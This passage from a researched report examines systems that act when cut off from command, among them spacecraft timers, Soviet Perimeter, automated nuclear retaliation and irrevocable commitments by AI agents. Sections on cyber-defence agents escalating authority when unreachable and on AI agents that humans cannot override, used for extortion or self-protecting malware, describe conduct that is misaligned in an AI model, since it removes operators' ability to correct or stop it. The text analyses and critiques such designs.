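Trafikverket's draft also uses a lease, a permission that expires unless it is renewed. At certain boundaries with another signalling system, the part of the movement authority that covers the route beyond the entry area is valid for only 30 seconds. The Radio Block Centre repeats the authority every 10 seconds, and each repeat restarts the countdown on board. If the radio fails, permission to enter the route expires within 30 seconds. According to the draft, this adds protection when a signaller manually releases a route during a radio disturbance. The permission will expire even if a message withdrawing it doesn't reach the train.

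Differences between national settings can cause problems at borders. A train that has gone 50 seconds without a message would carry on under the Swedish draft but would already be braking under the German rules. The ERTMS Users Group's *Border Crossings* (2024), a guide for railways that install the system, warns that a train may react unexpectedly if its radio session is disturbed where the permitted silence gets shorter or the reaction gets stricter. A train that turns back near the border may also keep the wrong country's values if the boundary is in a different place for each direction of travel. The guide recommends that the railways on both sides write joint scenarios that include degraded operation, and test as much as they can in a laboratory before trains run.

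### Spacecraft and the option of waiting

A space probe can't land or stop, and no one can retrieve it. But it coasts without help between manoeuvres, so it can often wait far longer for contact than an aircraft or a train can.

Many probes carry a command-loss timer that restarts whenever a valid command arrives. Engineers commonly set it to days or weeks, because long gaps are normal when ground antennas are serving other missions or the Sun is between the probe and Earth. If the timer runs out, the probe works through a list of possible repairs, such as switching to a spare receiver, trying another antenna or turning to find Earth again. It can't determine whether the fault is on board or on the ground, but it tries these repairs either way because it can only fix faults on board. If the cause is a broken antenna on Earth, the switching is probably unnecessary and still carries some risk,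 since a spare receiver may have an undetected fault.

A probe may also enter safe mode when the timer runs out or it detects some other fault. It switches off equipment it doesn't need, keeps its power supply and temperature within limits, tries to stay in touch with Earth and waits for instructions. This is a hold in the earlier table of responses, and the probe normally needs a command from the ground to leave it. Safe mode suits a probe that is cruising, but it can be the wrong response during an engine burn to enter orbit, because a probe that stops the burn may fly past the planet. Engineers can therefore program the probe to work around a fault and finish the burn.

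NASA JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) reports that planned commands sent by Voyager 2's controllers on 21 July 2023 accidentally pointed its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The spacecraft, which NASA launched in 1977, was 19.9 billion kilometres away. At that distance, the error was enough to stop it from receiving commands or returning data to Earth.

Voyager 2's program resets its orientation several times a year to keep the antenna pointing at Earth, and the next reset, due on 15 October, would have corrected its aim. The resets follow the calendar instead of a command-loss timer, so the spacecraft did not have to detect that anything was wrong. This also meant that there was no timeout to set too short or too long, and no risk of a false trigger. However, a scheduled reset comes no sooner when the need is urgent. Without other help, the controllers would have waited 86 days after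 the mistake.

They tried to shorten the wait. The project manager, Dodd, called October "a long time to wait", according to DW's *NASA detects 'heartbeat' after losing contact with Voyager 2*. By 1 August several antennas together had picked up Voyager 2's carrier signal, the radio wave that carries its data. The signal was too faint to yield any data, but it showed that the spacecraft was still working. A station in Canberra then sent a very powerful command, which NASA described as a "shout", telling the spacecraft to turn its antenna back. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and any reply would take just as long. Data began to arrive on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake.

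The automatic reset remained in place as a backup, so the controllers could try a command that might not work. The spacecraft stayed on its expected course throughout, so a failed attempt would have meant little more than some lost observing time. An aircraft with an hour of fuel has no comparable margin, so its plan has to work much sooner.

### Software agents cut off from their operators

In October 2017 a NATO research group held a workshop in Prague on software agents that would defend military networks and vehicles against cyberattack. Such agents would often lose contact. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) summarises the discussions. It proposes ideas for a future technology and reports no results from a working system.

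One group at the workshop proposed dividing an agent's actions into three kinds for when communication is poor. The agent would carry out the first kind as reflexes, which its human operator could not override. For the second, it would normally wait for an order, but if no order could arrive, it would fall back on a default that the operator knew beforehand. The third would have no default, because the agent could not judge the situation from its own sensors. The group gave the example of a missile that needs satellite data to find a target over the horizon. Without the data, the agent would have to wait.

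Two other participants, Blakely and Theron, set out a sequence of methods for an agent to reach a decision. It first checks whether the situation matches a pattern from earlier training. If that fails, it tries learning methods that use current data, provided it has enough time and power. It then asks a human operator, but skips this step if it has no link or no time. Next it tries to predict the results of its options a few moves ahead. A separate review stage checks each proposed action, and if it rejects one, the agent moves on to the next method. If no proposal passes, the agent enters a final stage they called "fail safe".

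Blakely and Theron asked what an agent should do when it can't reach its operator and every better method has failed to produce an acceptable decision. It might do nothing, act with less confidence that the action would be safe or effective, shut itself down, return home or destroy itself. Doing nothing and returning home resemble a drone holding its position or returning to base. Acting with less confidence is an escalation, because the agent takes more authority than it had while its operator could answer. It also does so at the worst time, when its better methods have already failed. The workshop's list of possible defensive measures included shutting down an entire computer system, so a mistake could cause much of the damage an attacker would.

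They concluded that no single action would suit every case, and that someone would have to choose a final response to match the mission and load it into the agent before deployment. An agent on a small drone might return home, while one that protects a ship's radar might do more harm by withdrawing than by staying. As with any precommitment, the response can't be updated if the mission changes while the agent is cut off.

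## How did the Soviet Perimeter system tie nuclear retaliation to silence?

In the 1970s, only a few people in Moscow could order a Soviet nuclear launch. If an American strike killed them before they gave the order, thousands of surviving warheads might go unused. Strategists call this a decapitation strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation.

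### Minutes to decide

The time Soviet leaders had to react depended on the missile. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, draws on an interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had overseen the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Korobushin said that satellites could detect an intercontinental missile about 30 minutes before impact, and that radar could confirm its path about 14 minutes before. An order from Moscow reached every launch site in 13 seconds. The leaders could therefore deliberate for more than ten minutes after radar confirmation and still launch before the first warhead landed.

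An accurate missile fired from a submarine near the coast or from Western Europe might leave Soviet leaders only a few minutes to respond. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, told Daily Kos (2009) that the Kremlin feared the American Pershing II could fly from West Germany to Moscow in six to ten minutes. Jimmy Carter had also signed a directive in 1980, PD-59, that made the Soviet leadership a target. According to Hoffman, Pentagon officials leaked that part on purpose so that Moscow would know.

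The Soviet defence ministry ordered the project's development in 1974, six years before PD-59 and nine before the first Pershing II missiles arrived in Germany, so these events can't explain why it began. They probably made an existing worry more urgent.

Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter, gave another reason for having it. A leader who receives a doubtful warning normally has to choose between launching at once, perhaps on a false alarm, and waiting, perhaps until it is too late. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could risk waiting, because retaliation would no longer depend on the leader's survival.

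### From the switch to the launch

Yarynich described the system's logic to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, whose article appeared in Wired in September 2009. Perimeter lay mostly dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. It then worked as follows:

1. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for signs that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil.
2. If they found any, the system checked whether it still had a link to the war room of the General Staff, the armed forces' central command.
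3. If the link worked and there were no further signs of attack for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down. Its designers took a working link to mean that someone was alive to order a response.
4. If the link was dead, launch authority passed to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.

In the last case, the officers needed no approval from anyone above them. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009), which summarises Thompson's article, says the system would bypass every layer of command.

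Hoffman gave a similar account, in which three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe buried outside Moscow. They could launch if all three conditions on a checklist were met: someone had turned the switch on, all communication with the leaders had stopped, and there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the Russian analyst Pavel Podvig's book on his country's arsenal, lists the same conditions but applies them to the command system as a whole, and describes Perimeter as one of that system's reserve communication channels. It also suggests that the supreme commander would probably authorise this kind of retaliation early in a conflict, together with the order bringing the forces to full readiness.

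In all three accounts, silence at most moves authority from the leaders to the bunker, and only when there is other evidence of an attack. When the interviewer, John Hines, asked Korobushin whether an earthquake might trigger the system, he replied that it was not on and would be activated only in a crisis. That answer addresses the risk in peacetime, but in a crisis the system would be on and its links would be more likely to fail for reasons short of a nuclear attack, such as sabotage or conventional bombing.

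Officers who decided to retaliate would fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to Podvig's chapter, the rockets would broadcast the launch order and authorisation codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews, and relay stations could probably pass the order to submarines and bombers. Korobushin said that the command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with just over 100 for ordinary missile silos. The United States had a comparable system that carried a radio transmitter on a Minuteman missile, but a person had to order its launch.

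The command rockets flew seven times from the Baikonur test range between 1979 and 1986. Six flights succeeded and one partly succeeded. Perimeter entered service in January 1985, before the flights ended.

The November 1984 exercise gives some outside evidence that the rockets worked as these accounts describe. Blair reported that US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that day, fired 40 minutes apart, and at first found them unremarkable. The interval would fit a command rocket that transmitted a launch order for part of an hour, followed by an ordinary missile that launched in response.

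### Was the decision automatic?

The main dispute is whether a person in the bunker had to decide to fire the command rockets or the equipment would fire them by itself. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that the officials whom Hines and his colleagues interviewed contradicted one another on this point. The table compares the officials' accounts with those of Blair and Yarynich.

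| Person | Position | Who or what fires the command rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Former deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | Sensors, once someone has switched the system on |
| Blair | American analyst and former missile launch officer | An almost wholly automatic system |
| Vitaly Katayev | Former arms adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee | Either the leadership, or sensors that a leader has released |
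| Andrian Danilevich | Former General Staff strategist | People, because the General Staff rejected automation |
| Viktor Surikov | Former deputy director of a missile research institute | Not sensors, because a marshal rejected that design |
| Yarynich | Former colonel who worked on Perimeter | Duty officers in the bunker |

Korobushin gave the most direct account. In December 1992 he told Hines that the system would launch all remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed, with no need for anyone "to push a button". His former job gives his account weight. But he was answering a question about PD-59 and arguing that it would have been futile, which gave him a reason to present retaliation as certain.

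Surikov told Hines nine months later that he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had helped to stop the automatic trigger he later revealed to the Americans. Surikov had little to gain from the story, since an engineer would normally rather say that the military had used his design, but he might not have known about a later version. Hines inferred that the rejection came after Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, which would put it shortly before Perimeter entered service or some time afterwards.

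Danilevich worked in the General Staff for 26 years and directed the writing of its main secret manual on strategy. In an interview that the National Security Archive published, he called automatic retaliation "a dangerous business because automation is automation". He said it could start a nuclear war by accident, so the General Staff had not developed the idea in practice. The transcript marks one phrase in this passage as unclear. Earlier in the interview, Danilevich had described a missile that launched after a massive strike and gave the signal for "automatic use" of the remaining weapons. When Hines remarked that somebody had to push a button in the American system, Danilevich agreed and added that the signal then went out automatically.

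That exchange suggests that the accounts may conflict partly because "automatic" can describe either the decision to fire a command rocket or the launch of the missiles that receive its signal. In his chapter, Podvig accepts that silo missiles could respond without their crews, but holds that a person had to launch the command rocket. A witness who called the system automatic might have meant only the missiles' response. But this can't explain all of Korobushin's testimony, because he specifically said that sensors would trigger the launch of the command rockets.

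Katayev's testimony falls between the two camps. In June 1993 he told Hines that the leadership could fire the command rockets directly if it had too little time for normal procedures. Alternatively, a leader could unblock a safety mechanism and leave the final launch decision to sensors near each rocket. People often quote Katayev as saying that the "Dead Hand" was definitely operational by the early 1980s, but Hines had asked whether the missiles were operational, so the answer may not have covered the sensors. Katayev is also not a fully independent witness, because Korobushin's interview had taken place in Katayev's office and Katayev had joined in.

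When Blair's article appeared in 1993, The Independent reported that most of the specialists The New York Times consulted found its theory unlikely but not impossible. By 2007, Blair himself was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic".

Hoffman and Podvig both conclude that the Soviet Union considered full automation and dropped it, but they describe somewhat different plans. Hoffman says the designers drew up a version without the men in the bunker, then decided it was too risky to leave the decision to computers. According to Podvig's chapter, the rejected version was closer to a pure dead man's switch. A leader would activate it at the first signs of an attack, and it would fire the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. The planners abandoned it because the order to stop might not get through. After a false alarm, a broken link would have been enough to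 start a nuclear war.

Hoffman and Thompson add no independent witness, since both relied on Yarynich. Thompson spoke with him at length, according to ABC News. According to a note to Podvig's chapter, there was "almost no information" about Russian nuclear command, and the chapter's sources were Blair, Yarynich and the defence writer Steven Zaloga. The interviews with Korobushin and Surikov also have weaknesses, because they survive as summaries based on notes instead of full transcripts, and both men were recalling events from years before.

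American tracking of the 1984 exercise supports the existence of the command rockets. Almost everything reported about how the decision to fire them would be made comes from interviews, or from books and articles that draw on them. That includes the switch, the sensors, the order of the checks, the officers in the bunker and the rejection of full automation. On balance, the testimony suggests that a human would make the decision, because three people with inside knowledge separately said that the Soviet military had not adopted a fully automatic trigger.

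Hoffman called the officers a "human firewall", but how well they could guard against a mistaken launch depends on how much freedom they had. If they had orders to launch whenever three conditions were met, they would have exercised almost no judgment of their own. Freedom to doubt the sensors could have let them stop a launch based on a false alarm, though they would have had few ways to check the alarm after losing contact with the leadership.

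### Two other answers to the loss of command

Carter (1985), a physicist who later became US defence secretary, described two duties that nuclear forces have to reconcile: negative control, which means not firing until told to, and positive control, which means responding reliably to a genuine order. Every plan for the loss of command has to favour one of these duties, and Perimeter favoured positive control.

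From the late 1950s, the US Strategic Air Command could send bombers towards the Soviet Union on warning of an attack, so that they would not be destroyed on the ground. The crews flew to a set point outside Soviet territory and turned back unless they received a coded order to proceed. The Air Force first called this procedure "fail-safe" and later "positive control", because the crews needed a positive order to attack. In Carter's terms it was negative control, because a crew that heard nothing turned back.

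The arrangement let commanders react to a doubtful warning without starting a war. A false alarm like the telephone failure of 1961 would have wasted fuel and created some risk of an accident. The arrangement depended on bombers being able to turn back, which ballistic missiles can't do after launch. It didn't solve the problem of decapitation, because the bombers would also have turned back if their commanders had died before sending the order. The United States dealt with this separately by keeping a general and staff aboard a flying command post from 1961 to 1990, ready to give the order if the headquarters on the ground had been destroyed.

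Each new British prime minister writes a sealed letter of instructions to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, and the crew keeps it in a safe on board. The commander may open it only after a series of checks shows that an attack has destroyed the government. One check, according to the historian Peter Hennessy, is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The contents are secret, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Prime ministers are generally thought to choose among four orders: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command.

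These letters are a precommitment, but silence only leads the commander to open an envelope, and the order inside may be to do nothing. The commander can also spend much longer on the checks than officers in a bunker could, because a submarine hidden at sea will probably survive the first strike and doesn't have to fire within minutes.

Danilevich made a similar argument about the Soviet Union's own forces. Mobile missiles and submarines gave it a reserve that an enemy could hardly destroy, and planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage. He said this reserve, together with several alternative command centres, took the place of an automatic system.

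### What Russian officials have said since 2011

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret throughout the Cold War, which Hoffman and Yarynich considered a mistake. Russian officers have since confirmed that it exists but said little about how it works. In December 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that it was still operational.

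Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, as saying in 2018 that Perimeter was working and "has even been improved". The interviewer had asked what Russia could do if American missiles in Europe cut the warning time to two or three minutes, and Yesin warned that the system might then become ineffective. Perimeter can pass an order only to missiles that have survived the first strike, so it gives less assurance as that strike becomes faster and more accurate. Yesin also said that Russia would consider a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes if the United States deployed such missiles in Europe.

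In November 2020, Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command system, however modern it already was. The Moscow Times (2020) reported the meeting and, drawing on earlier reports rather than Putin's remarks, described Perimeter as a system that would launch missiles automatically. This description shows that the 1993 account has persisted despite the later testimony.

Perimeter returned to the news on 31 July 2025, during an online argument between Donald Trump and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who was then deputy chairman of the country's Security Council. Medvedev reminded Trump of the dangers of the "Dead Hand", using only the system's nickname. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response, but did not specify whether they carried nuclear weapons or only ran on nuclear power. Medvedev had revealed nothing about Perimeter's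 condition or design.

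## Does a preset threat to retaliate make attack less likely?

A country that has just suffered a nuclear attack gains little by retaliating, because retaliation cannot bring back the dead and may provoke another strike. An enemy who expects the survivors to reason this way may doubt that they will retaliate, and so attack. Precommitment is meant to solve this problem by fixing the response in advance, so that leaders cannot change their minds later.

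The American economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea that a threat can be more credible when the side making it cannot back down, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other can avoid a crash only by swerving. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies this idea to automated launch systems. A computer set to retaliate would do so even if retaliation had become pointless, unless someone had programmed it to take that into account.

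Schelling also saw that a threat could work even if it might not be carried out. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and used the example of two mountaineers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But if one moves closer to the edge, a fatal slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger.

A small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack. Suppose an enemy would gain 10 from an attack without retaliation and lose 100 from an attack with it. On average, the enemy would lose by attacking once the chance of retaliation exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the enemy already thinks the chance is 50%, a machine that raises it to 100% shouldn't change the decision. The machine matters mainly when the enemy believes that a first strike would almost certainly prevent retaliation, which is what Soviet planners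 feared.

A device set to retaliate automatically can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel unseen takes on all the danger and gains no advantage. Announcing the device may not be enough, because the enemy has to believe that it exists, works and is switched on.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of preset retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine, a computer linked to sensors and set to destroy all human life if, for example, five nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. Kahn granted that such a machine could be frightening, credible and perhaps cheap, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. He also thought the consequences of a deterrent failing should be tolerable, and any failure of this one would kill everyone.

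### Fewer attacks against false triggers

A simple model makes Kahn's objection more precise. Suppose that without a device, attacks come at a yearly rate a, and each does damage D. With the device, attacks come at a lower rate b, but false triggers come at a rate f. Either event now costs D + R, where R is the extra damage from retaliation. A false trigger costs as much as an attack because the enemy, struck without warning, would presumably strike back. The device reduces the expected damage only if:

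aD > (b + f)(D + R)

Suppose the device cuts the rate of attack from 0.5% a year to 0.1%, and R equals D. The left side is then 0.5% of D, and the right side is (0.1% + f) × 2D. The device therefore helps only if f, the rate of false triggers, is below 0.15% a year, or about one in 670 years. The table shows how quickly this limit falls as retaliation becomes more destructive.

| Extra damage from retaliation | Highest acceptable rate of false triggers | Equivalent to one in |
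|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% a year | 250 years |
| Equal to D | 0.15% a year | 670 years |
| Three times D | 0.025% a year | 4,000 years |
| Four times D | Zero | Never |

In the last row, a perfectly reliable device only breaks even, although it prevents four attacks in five. Kahn's machine does far worse because it would have killed everyone, about three billion people when he wrote. If an ordinary attack would have killed 100 million, the machine would have multiplied the deaths by 30. Attacks and false triggers together would have had to come less than once in 6,000 years for the machine to reduce expected deaths.

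The answer also depends on whose deaths the government counts. A government that cares only about its own citizens may set R much lower than one that counts everybody, and therefore accept a less reliable device.

The model assumes that nobody would retaliate without the device, which is rarely true. If people would retaliate after half of all attacks anyway, the cost without the device would be higher, and the limit on f would rise from 0.15% to 0.275%. But the enemy would then already expect retaliation half the time, so the device would probably prevent fewer attacks. If it cut the attack rate only to 0.3%, the limit would fall to 0.075%.

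Yearly averages also don't show when the danger occurs. Leaders might switch on a device like Perimeter only in a severe crisis, when both attacks and broken links are more likely. If such a crisis comes once every 20 years, a limit of 0.15% a year allows a 3% chance of a false trigger per crisis. The device would have to meet that limit in the worst conditions it will ever face, so 3% is more demanding than it sounds.

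The enemy may also respond in ways that a fixed rate b doesn't account for, such as building a similar device. If a launch by either device would set off the other, each country faces the risk of false triggers from both.

### The case for a device that lets leaders wait

The model leaves out Yarynich's argument that leaders who trust the device can wait when a warning is doubtful. Suppose leaders launch on false warnings at a rate of 0.2% a year without the device and 0.05% with it, and each such launch also causes a loss of D + R. Including this benefit in the earlier example, where R equals D, raises the limit on false triggers by the difference between those two rates, from 0.15% to 0.3%. A device that prevents enough hasty launches could be worth having even if it deters nobody.

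Yarynich's argument also explains Soviet secrecy better. The device could deter an attack only if the enemy knew about it, but it could calm the Soviet leadership even if no one else knew. Still, the Soviets could have gained both benefits by making the device public.

The claim that Perimeter made Soviet leaders calmer comes from a man who helped build it. He offered a plausible motive but no case in which a leader waited because the system was on, and nobody outside the Soviet command can say how much calmer it made anyone. The opposite effect is also possible, because a leader who feels safe from a decapitation strike might take more risks earlier in a crisis.

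### Petrov and the record of false alarms

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and did not pass it on as a warning of attack. The satellites had indicated only five missiles, far fewer than he expected in a first strike, and ground radar had not confirmed them. The usual explanation for the false alarm is sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had passed the warning on.

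A machine set to launch on satellite warning alone would have fired that night. Perimeter, as Yarynich described it, would not have fired even if it had been in service and switched on, because no warhead had exploded and Moscow was still in contact. The incident is strong evidence against automatic launch on warning, but much weaker evidence against a device that waits for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with Moscow.

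People can also feed a reliable machine misleading data. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and the resulting bias contributed to the nuclear scare over Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise. A leader who relied on such estimates might have switched on a retaliation system without good reason.

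False warnings have been common. In 1980, US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported 147 in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks. That is about 98 a year, but this rate can't be used as f because people caught every one before a launch. At that rate, later checks would have to stop all but about 1 in 65,000 false warnings to keep the chance of a false trigger below 0.15% a year.

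The historical record is too short to show whether any system is that reliable. When something has not happened in n years, a common statistical rule puts its yearly rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Perimeter entered service in January 1985, and no false launch is publicly known in the nearly 42 years since. By this rule, its rate of false triggers is below about 7% a year, but that upper bound is almost 50 times the limit in the example. The bound should be even higher, because the system was probably switched off for most of that time. Confirming a rate below 0.15% a year would take about 2,000 years without a false trigger.

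The benefit is just as hard to measure. If the chance of an attack is 0.5% a year, the chance of none in 42 years is 81%. At 0.1% a year, it is 96%. Four decades without a nuclear attack on Russia therefore only slightly favor the lower rate, and they don't show whether Perimeter reduced the risk.

### What surveys can add

Because there is so little history to go on, Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In the first study, 800 members of the public read a vague version of the warning. Half of them then read that Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon but would make the final decision himself. The other half read that an AI system would launch it automatically, and that Western intelligence had confirmed the system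 was on.

People who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant to defy the threat, with 20% strongly opposed to using missiles or aircraft to defend Estonia, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

The wording may have exaggerated the difference, because one sentence stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence when they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the public and then with 117 members of Parliament. All three studies gave some evidence that automation made threats more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public in the study also thought an automated system was more likely to cause accidental nuclear use, but the members of Parliament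 did not.

These experiments support Schelling's claim that giving up control can make a threat more believable, but they are weaker evidence about a dead man's switch. The imagined machine responds to NATO aircraft to protect a conquest. Perimeter was meant to answer a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and even scholars who doubt most nuclear threats tend to find that one credible. Automation therefore adds least to the credibility of the threat that people use to justify it.

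A more credible threat does not necessarily make the country issuing it safer. In the first study, explicit nuclear threats of both kinds made people see Russia as more dangerous and support military spending more than the vague warning did. Schwartz and Horowitz say their results are no reason for states to adopt automated systems.

### The proposal for an American "Dead Hand"

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need an automated response system based on artificial intelligence. They worried that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide what to do and send the order. The existing command system dated from the Cold War, when missiles launched from deep inside Soviet territory gave the United States longer to react.

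Perimeter waited for explosions to confirm an attack. If an American system had to respond before any warheads landed, it would have to rely on warning sensors instead, as a machine in Petrov's place would have done.

In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) summed up the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. A month after the proposal appeared, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue". Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly supported military AI but said that month that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause.

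The literature that Schwartz and Horowitz review raises several objections to automating a launch. Almost no data from real nuclear wars exists to train such a system. Human supervisors may trust it too readily or have no time to correct it. An attacker might hack it to start a war or to prevent retaliation. In war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system chose to do so. A more automated system could have more such weaknesses.

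Lowther and McGiffin reasonably argue that leaving the decision to a person also carries risk if that person has only a few minutes, and that a good warning system might make fewer mistakes than a frightened president. But AI that improves warning doesn't need the authority to launch. It could instead give a president better information, or more time to use it.

Presidents can also make retaliation more certain by relying on missile submarines or by giving other people the authority to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz report that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority in various circumstances. An officer who has it may launch without good reason, but can also doubt an alarm.

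The two specialists renewed their case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), arguing that nobody knew whether the current system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision after a launch or an explosion. That uncertainty is a good reason to test and strengthen the system, but a weaker reason to automate it, because nobody knows how often the replacement would trigger falsely either.

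### What governments have promised

American policy has since moved towards keeping a person in control. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists the main commitments. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop in all cases.

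In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, China called in a white paper for all relevant weapons to remain under human control. Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

It is less clear what these promises rule out. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is in the loop if a person must select and authorise a weapon's targets, and on the loop if the person can only step in to stop it. A government with a fully automatic version of Perimeter could claim that switching it on was the human decision, even if nobody made another one before the launch. Governments have not agreed on a definition that would settle the matter.

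Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching a weapon, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He wants a binding agreement if possible, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts proposed their own safeguards for military AI. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes the proposal as building on the Biden-Xi principle.

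The United States may adopt a firmer rule. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would ban AI and autonomous technology from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Because the ban covers autonomy as well as AI, it could apply to a simple sensor trigger that uses no machine learning. It would not stop AI from being used to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning that too. The committee's leaders released negotiated text for the whole bill on 8 December 2026 (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The launch ban will take effect only if the final law includes it.

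A ban of this kind gives up whatever credibility an automatic threat might add so that a person can refuse to act on a false alarm. This trade-off seems sensible, given how little anyone can prove about the benefit of an automatic threat.

### Irrevocable commitments among AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about precommitment to AI agents that deal with one another. Binding commitments can be useful. For example, an AI system that reliably erases private information after using it may be easier to trust than a person, who can't forget on demand.

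An AI agent that nobody can override can make threats more credible, because it might carry out a self-destructive threat that a person might back down from. Hammond and colleagues point out that this gives people a reason to hand over control, since a commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene. They list extortion as one possible use. Malware that deters its own removal works on the same principle.

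They also warn of a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself first. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of a resource, and each commits to refusing any deal that gives it less than 70. If both commit before learning of the other's move, they can't reach a deal and both get nothing. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and each may have had a sound reason to commit early. If the agents controlled weapons and had committed to retaliating, they might have to carry out threats that neither side wanted to test.

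Hammond and colleagues describe Perimeter, one of their two case studies, as automatic and largely irrevocable. Officers would probably have made the final decision, so it is a doubtful example of a machine that nobody could stop. It is also an odd example of a credible threat, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. The other case is a US missile defence system that shot down a British aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted its assessment. This is evidence that people may fail to stop an automated weapon when they can, but the system was not part of a threat or commitment to anyone.

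Their discussion of commitment otherwise relies on game theory and includes no experiment on AI agents that make irrevocable threats. They say that agents with such powers are not yet widespread and recommend studying the risks before that changes. Researchers could, for instance, let agents in a simulated dispute choose whether to bind themselves, add false alarms, and measure how often a binding threat prevents a conflict and how often it causes one. These measurements would estimate b and f for the simulation, but not for a real crisis.

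Hammond and colleagues also suggest limiting the commitments that AI agents may make and designing agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change. An agent that can withdraw a threat is safer if it has misread the situation, but the other side may expect it to back down. Designers can avoid some of this trade-off by treating promises and threats differently. For example, an agent could be made unable to take back a promise to delete private data, while a human could still cancel any threat it makes.

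## What do armed drones do when their link is jammed?

Designers have a strong reason to let a small attack drone continue its attack after it loses its link. A camera drone usually hovers or flies home when this happens, but an attack drone that hovers is easy to shoot down, and one that flies home brings live explosives back to its own side. If it turned back whenever its link failed, anyone with a jammer could also stop the attack.

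### Why jamming favours weapons that finish alone

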